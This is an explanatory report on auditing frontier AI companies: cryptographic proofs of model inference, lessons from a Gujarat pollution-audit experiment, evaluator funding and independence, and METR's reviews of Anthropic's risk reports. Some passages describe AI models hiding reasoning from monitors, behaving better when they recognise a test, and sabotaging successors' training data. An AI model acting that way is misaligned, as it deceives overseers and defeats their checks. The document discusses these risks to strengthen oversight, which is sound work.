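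Song objects that systems like FlashProve prove what a modified copy of the model does. They replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which is easier to prove but gives slightly different results. Solberg reports that FlashProve's copy and the original model rank different tokens highest at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable the figure is 13.7%. A company could remove the discrepancy by serving the whole-number version to its customers, with some loss of quality. Otherwise, its proofs show what the copy would write, which sometimes differs from what the model its customers use would write.

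FlashProve-Next is meant to check the arithmetic the provider actually uses, and it saves computation by proving only a sample of it. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation on every reply and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. So many samples are needed because a dishonest provider could privately generate proofs until the random checks happened to miss the faults. Song, an independent researcher, is the paper's only author, so outside tests of these claims would be especially useful.

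Merkle trees allow spot checks that take even less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate number in the model's calculation, then reveals a randomly chosen path through it. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a full run of a model with seven billion parameters. But the provider has to reveal some of the weights, and the check can miss an error elsewhere in the calculation.

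Proofs of training could help an auditor check whether a company really trained its model on the data it showed them. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates proving times for models with 0.125 billion to 13 billion parameters by timing individual operations on synthetic data and adding up the results, without proving a complete training run. Even a complete proof would cover only the training that the company declared. If the company had then trained the model further on other data, it could still prove the declared run and publish the commitment to that earlier version, so the auditor would have to compare the commitment with the model that customers use.

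## Who chooses, pays and can restrict the auditor

Deep access and tamper-evident records are useful only if the auditor wants to find violations and is free to report them. When the auditee chooses the auditor and pays the fee, an auditor known for strictness may lose work to a more lenient one. If the auditee can also edit the report, readers may never learn what a strict auditor found. Even without a bribe, an auditor who hopes to be rehired may interpret ambiguous results in the client's favor.

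### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to send a yearly emissions audit to the state's Pollution Control Board, and each plant has hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

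The existing rules looked strict. The Board recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably didn't take all the readings they reported.

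The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
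3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

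The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare both groups' audits with independent readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The back-checks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system lowered that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

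These results imply that the probability of a clean report for a reading that broke the limit was about 65% under the old system and about 14% under the new one, assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. About a third of the readings reported as compliant under the old system had broken the limit, compared with about one in 12 under the new one.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that a given firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

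Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. A few extreme readings at plants under the old system contributed to the difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap such readings.

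The dirtiest plants had good reason to respond, because the Board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to roughly 10% of the plants. Making the audits more honest might have changed little if the Board had ignored them.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, back-checks or accuracy pay, because the researchers introduced them as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately. Accuracy pay started a year after the rest, and the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations then. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

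Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Back-checks provide only a weak incentive if plants can hire the most lenient auditor, and a plant can still pay an assigned auditor on the side if nobody checks the readings. An AI company that put its audit fees into a central fund but kept choosing its auditors therefore couldn't expect the same 80% reduction.

### Who could pay for AI audits

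The simplest arrangement is for the AI company to pay. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for the work of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, according to CNBC (2026). Anthropic says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, asks some companies to cover its costs but never lets payment depend on the results. That rule prevents a company from offering a bonus for a good result, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again.

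If several companies paid into a pool, no single company could punish an auditor by withholding a fee. But the companies might share an interest in lenient audits, so someone other than the companies would need to control the pool. The Gujarat researchers raised the money for their pool, so their experiment didn't test one funded by the companies being audited.

A regulator or other independent body could also choose the auditor and have the company pay. This would stop the company from shopping for a lenient auditor, at little cost to the public. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, though, because there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy non-profit Fathom (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). The auditor also needs the right expertise, since an expert on pathogens can't audit a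 company's monitoring software. The independent body might have to draw at random from two or three qualified candidates or choose one itself.

Philanthropic funding lets auditors avoid taking fees from the companies they audit. METR says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies or their employees, and AVERI took no payment for its double-blind test of Google's model. CNBC reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Donors can fund work that no company would commission, but they can also withdraw their support, and evaluators still need the company to give them access.

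Governments could pay for audits or decide who may carry them out. Fathom has proposed that governments license independent verification organisations to test AI companies against safety criteria. Freedman warns that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on AI companies for revenue might start "rubber-stamping stuff". A licence alone may not prevent this, since Gujarat's auditors did it even though they were certified by the state and could lose their certificates.

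Back-checks would also need adapting. A second team could repeat a sample of an evaluator's tests, much as the engineering colleges repeated pollution readings. But no instrument can measure whether a company took a warning seriously enough. If auditors earned more for agreeing with the second team on such questions, they might just learn to guess its answers.

### Dependence without a fee

An evaluator that takes no money from the companies it examines can still depend on them. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens, the units companies use to charge for their models. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some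 METR staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies.

This kind of dependence can affect what an evaluator writes. After METR and Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they said they had stood by their findings and, beyond OpenAI's redactions, had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, according to Reuters. Even an evaluator with secure finances may still worry that a critical report could stop the next company with an incident from calling anyone in.

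A more ordinary conflict arises when an auditor has other business with the auditee. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture might therefore lose much more than an audit fee if Faculty's findings damaged the relationship. There is no evidence that this has influenced Faculty's work, but NPR found that the press releases about the evaluation partnership didn't mention the possible conflict.

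### What evaluators asked for

Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. SecureBio, which helped write it, has published an account of how it applies the standard:

- It asks for a version of the model close to the one that customers will use, and another without safety filters or safety training. Its public report states which versions it received and whether its access was too limited.
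- It discloses its funding and other conflicts of interest, and doesn't let AI developers control its work.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public report.
- Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information for redaction. They can't remove results because those results are unfavourable.
- If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

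Evaluators have little power to enforce these conditions. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. According to NPR, SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five days but received only four, so it reduced the scope of its assessment. The standard did at least ensure that readers learned about the time shortage.

In September 2026, evaluators published an open letter with minimum conditions for working inside AI companies. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The letter calls for evaluators to have control over their own findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation (Reuters). It also argues that they shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture appears not to meet.

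On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access (Reuters). Private interviews matter because an employee may be less frank about a manager's decisions if a colleague is listening.

### The dispute over publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the companies' negotiations with evaluators told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One of the two sources said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

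Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of the company's discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

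The companies are reasonably concerned about trade secrets, but some secrets are also evidence about risk. For example, a new model design might let an AI do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Competitors would want to know how the design worked, but so would anyone relying on a monitor that reads the AI's written reasoning. An evaluator who couldn't mention the design might struggle to explain why the monitor had become less reliable.

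On 15 October, Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators, which Reuters describes as follows.

| Tier | Access | Exclusions | Right to publish | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Not itemised | Only with Anthropic's approval | Anthropic can withhold approval |
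| Second | More information than in the first tier | Not itemised | No approval needed | Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
| Third (METR) | Six staff have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | No approval needed | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they hide |

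Neither Reuters nor UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has placed Faculty in one of these tiers. The original plan was to give Faculty access similar to an employee's, but Anthropic said in October that its partnerships with groups other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

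METR's terms are much better than those of its earlier work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed several companies, which couldn't veto the report. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without public notice. If a company with alarming results had withdrawn, the remaining results would have made the industry look safer than it was. METR also didn't explicitly note every redaction.

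A right to approve reports has a similar weakness if a company uses several evaluators. In the earlier example, an outside check missed 30% of breaches, and one clean result lowered a reader's estimate of a breach from 20% to about 7%. Now suppose a company privately hires three such evaluators and publishes a clean report if it gets one. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one clean report after a breach is:

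1 − (1 − 0.30)³ ≈ 66%

The chance of a breach after the published report is then about 14%, twice what a reader who knew of only one evaluator would estimate. Companies could prevent this by announcing every evaluation before it begins. Anthropic has already named SecureBio and the chapter it is reviewing, so people would notice if no report appeared.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

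Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. He wrote that the company told him verbally it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

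Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied sharing any. Wang wrote that remaining staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside groups.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to the researchers raising safety concerns. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said an investigation had found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. OpenAI also said that it generally kept employment matters private, agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to working with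 outside assessors.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing the evidence, but the two accounts overlap. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the alleged misconduct included sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI maintained that the misconduct went further.

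Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers, the case could make its other employees less willing to help an auditor. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that somebody would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders (CNBC). Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't easily tell which conversations are safe. Written rules about what staff may tell an auditor would help, as would a promise not to punish people who follow them. Anthropic has partly done this by encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks (UA.News).

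### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its protocols cover the scope of the work, secure facilities, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the assignments:

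- **Apollo Research** will study whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. It will have access to training data, flagged behaviour and some unreleased models.
- **METR** will carry out two assessments, one of alignment (whether a model follows its developers' intentions) and one of monitoring. Both focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
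- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training. It will publish what it discovers, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Goodfire's assignment is therefore closer to consultancy than the others are. It may still reveal problems, but an organisation whose main job is to help developers fix a model may not be well placed to judge their decision to release it.

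OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Under Apollo's terms, assessors who are contacted by an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. That could deter the employees an auditor most needs to hear from, those with a worry they don't want to raise with their manager. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also has a process for giving assessors official statements about things they have learned informally.

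In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of partners and the value of their projects but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That conclusion seems fair. Four specialised teams may learn more about their chosen subjects than one general team would, but none appears free to extend its investigation as far as a problem requires.

### Size, familiarity and leaks

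Evaluators may have too few people to do the job, even with the access METR has at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal reviews, training documents and incident reports, and would miss problems in anything they didn't get to.

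Sampling partly addresses this objection. If it takes half an hour to read a transcript, six people could read a random sample of 300 in 25 hours each, and finding no problems would support a claim about millions of transcripts. But sampling works less well for one-off decisions, such as a choice to release a model despite a warning. Six people can investigate a few of those thoroughly, and their report should list the ones they didn't examine. Hiring enough people to do more will take time, since METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff (CNBC).

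Evaluators who work beside a company's employees every day may also come to share their outlook. The Gujarat results are encouraging because the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors visited each plant for only about three days a year, so they had less opportunity to make friends than METR's staff have at Anthropic. Rotating auditors may help, but it isn't enough by itself, since Gujarat's three-year limit was already in force when auditors were falsifying 29% of readings.

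Cooling-off periods can stop evaluators from moving straight into jobs at the company they have just assessed. An evaluation organisation could also ask staff who never work on site to review the embedded team's conclusions. Avoiding personal ties completely is probably unrealistic, because people with the necessary expertise have often worked together before.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is useful because those examiners also work inside private companies and see confidential material. But Krell points out that large banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. More importantly, bank examiners work for a regulator and the bank can't send them away, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and its right to publish comes from an agreement with the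 company it is assessing.

Outsiders could also leak secrets, deliberately or by accident. METR says it limits this risk by checking staff's backgrounds, using codenames for unreleased models and letting only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's answers. But earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in a separate incident attackers probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case, although this is also a self-report.

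Some of the other protections that companies and evaluators have discussed would make audits worse. Reuters reports that one proposal was to have company employees observe embedded evaluators at work. If this included interviews, evaluators couldn't hold them in private. Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. If this applied to whole organisations, METR couldn't work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and one of them would lose an experienced evaluator. Applying it only to individuals would protect secrets with less harm to audits, if METR kept the two teams' information separate.

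## What outside reviewers found in AI companies' own risk reports

Since October 2025, METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. These reviews show what an outsider with confidential access finds in a company's self-reports, and how much of it the public gets to read.

### The pilot sabotage report, October 2025

Anthropic wrote its first risk report as practice for possible duties under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous models. The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its deployed models was very low but not fully negligible.

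The company considered nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also gave three general reasons for thinking the risk was low: Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the confidential evidence behind its verdict. Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a critique by one of its own teams, and sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour. METR also asked the company to confirm an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which its judgement would depend. It then asked follow-up questions in writing and in interviews, such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee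 had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

METR graded each major claim on whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It rated none of its criticisms "critical", meaning likely to affect the report's key conclusion. It agreed that the risk was low, but only "mostly" agreed with two of the three general reasons. Its main objection was that a model might act on a bad intention without ever writing it down, so people who read the model's reasoning could miss it. METR also disputed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4's weakness against jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, suggested it could not carry out complex plans. It thought this weakness had almost no bearing on the model's ability to carry out such plans.

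Anthropic changed its report in response to a draft of METR's review. The draft contained 17 minor and six significant criticisms, and the final version contained nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new.

Anthropic redacted little, marked each redaction where it occurred, and asked METR to comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified. METR thought they were. METR also thought the conclusion held for a newer model, Opus 4.1, but it relied on redacted information for this, so readers cannot check that judgment themselves.

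### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

Anthropic made much the same claim about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR received the unredacted report and published reviews of both the 11 February version and the revised 3 March version. It recommended that people read the earlier review, because it covers the report as METR first received it. Publishing both reviews is good practice, because readers of the second review alone would not have known how much correction the original report needed.

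METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried most about Anthropic's alignment assessment, because the model might have behaved better when it recognised a test. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

METR based its confidence partly on weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident. That is fair evidence about a model already on sale, but a reviewer who has to decide before a release won't have it. It is also weak evidence about anything a model would attempt only in rare circumstances.

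### The February report's section on automated research, May 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also covered the danger of AI automating research and development (R&D), including AI research. The company argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

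Much of the problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR criticised the number of people surveyed, the wording of the questions and the coarse answer options. Even if 20 randomly chosen researchers all said that a model could not replace a junior colleague, as many as 14% of the research staff might plausibly think it could. METR had also found in earlier research that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

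METR also pointed out that Anthropic had considered only whether AI could fully automate research, although AI might speed up research substantially, and dangerously, long before then.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. The tests are stronger evidence than the absence of reports, since a company that had automated something valuable might keep quiet about it.

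METR again reviewed both the original report and planned changes to it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic had not asked for comments on any specific redactions. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey, none of which the public could examine, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have left this material out. A statement that a report has no redactions is therefore only partly reassuring, because a company can leave evidence out of a report instead of redacting it.

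### Two lighter reviews in autumn 2026

METR's later work on Anthropic varied a good deal in depth. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through the interface developers use. It examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, or whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. It did not check whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in its policies. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

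In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes to the review after hearing from Anthropic, but kept its conclusions.

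Both documents disclose these limits. But a newspaper could accurately call either one "METR's independent review of Anthropic", and a reader would not guess from that phrase that only one involved any testing, which lasted ten days.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data

On 5 November 2026, METR published a much deeper investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A companion document reviews what Anthropic wrote about this in August.

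METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They put in the equivalent of two and a half people working full time and held about 15 interviews. The newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of the data it saw, including test scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trains them, computing budgets, records of which staff had contributed to which advances, and the company's forecasts for a future model.

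METR still depended on Anthropic for its evidence. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting data, analysing it and commenting on the work. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so the public learned only that the check was dropped.

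METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had grown before and after October 2025:

acceleration = growth per year since October 2025 ÷ growth per year before

Scores rose an estimated 1.9 times as fast in the most recent year as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

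The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of method. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. Allowing for some of this uncertainty, METR thought progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if it was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

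Benchmarks also favour work that is easy to check, so they might exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look like acceleration.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

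Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure for their own work. In informal polls, those using its most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff had answered with little effort and partly because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster to the same degree. Suppose half of a project consists of writing code, and the other half of waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast and leaves the waiting unchanged, the project as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast:

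1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.8

An employee could therefore report a twelvefold gain quite honestly at a company whose progress had not even doubled.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. This is a good argument for long reviews, since METR might have reported a view it later abandoned if it had left after three weeks.

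### The July models and the early-warning threshold

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered events up to 15 July, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as "low". But its best tests had become too easy for its models, so it was less confident in that rating than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because a company sets such a threshold below the level of real danger to have time to prepare. A company that doesn't notice it has crossed the threshold loses some of that time.

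METR could make this criticism because it read both the public and private versions of the August report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the public claim that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

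The public sentence accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess but left out the company's doubt. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" would reasonably have assumed that Anthropic was sure. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Several other figures for Anthropic's acceleration appeared that autumn. They are easy to confuse because they cover different models and don't all measure the same thing.

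| Statement | Models or period covered | What the figure compares | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report, public version | Up to 15 July | Research speed with AI and without it | Below 2 | Benzinga |
| Anthropic's August report, private version | Up to 15 July | Research speed with AI and without it | Just below 2, possibly above | Brinsa |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Described only as a speed-up | At least 1.5 | thezvi |
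| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Without the newest unreleased models | Recent progress and earlier progress | 1.7 | Infobae |
| METR's November assessment | Up to October, with the newest unreleased models | Recent progress and earlier progress | 1.9 | METR |

(A system card is the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests.)

METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because METR included models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. METR could include them only because it had inside access. Thezvi observes that someone looking only at public models could have argued that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

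METR's figure of 1.9 and Anthropic's August claim of "below 2" have different baselines, so the first does not confirm the second. Anthropic compared its research progress with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR compared recent progress with earlier progress, when Anthropic's researchers may already have had some help from AI. If AI had made research 1.2 times as fast in the earlier period and caused all of the later acceleration, research would now be about 2.3 times as fast as without AI (1.2 × 1.9). If other causes contributed to the acceleration, the figure would be lower. The private version supports METR's criticism of the August report better than the 1.9 does.

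Anthropic has also published data on how much of its AI research Claude leads. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated from this that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. But the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research, since Claude could take over a quarter of the projects and finish them no sooner than people would have.

### Anthropic's reply

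Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

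METR said only that the July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment quoted by thezvi. Based on her reading of the November assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

On 20 November, METR followed up with tests of publicly available models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on abilities that bear on AI research, which, according to its full title, are also getting harder to measure. Other researchers can try to reproduce such tests without Anthropic's permission, but the tests can't replace data on models the company hasn't released.

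### What the redactions removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, a broader right than it later agreed to for METR's embedded team. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them.

METR could not prevent this, but it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them. It did both in a statement at the top of the assessment and in a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better results from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

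This information helps readers see which conclusions need the most caution. The estimate of 1.9 is fairly well supported in public because METR published its confidence interval and the results of other methods, though readers still have to trust Anthropic's scores for its unreleased models. Readers have to trust METR much more on the finding that no bottleneck is in sight, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

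Thezvi infers from the redactions that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret it. Publishing that evidence might not settle the matter.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, and so worsen the risks that worried METR. He also called the information commercially sensitive. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

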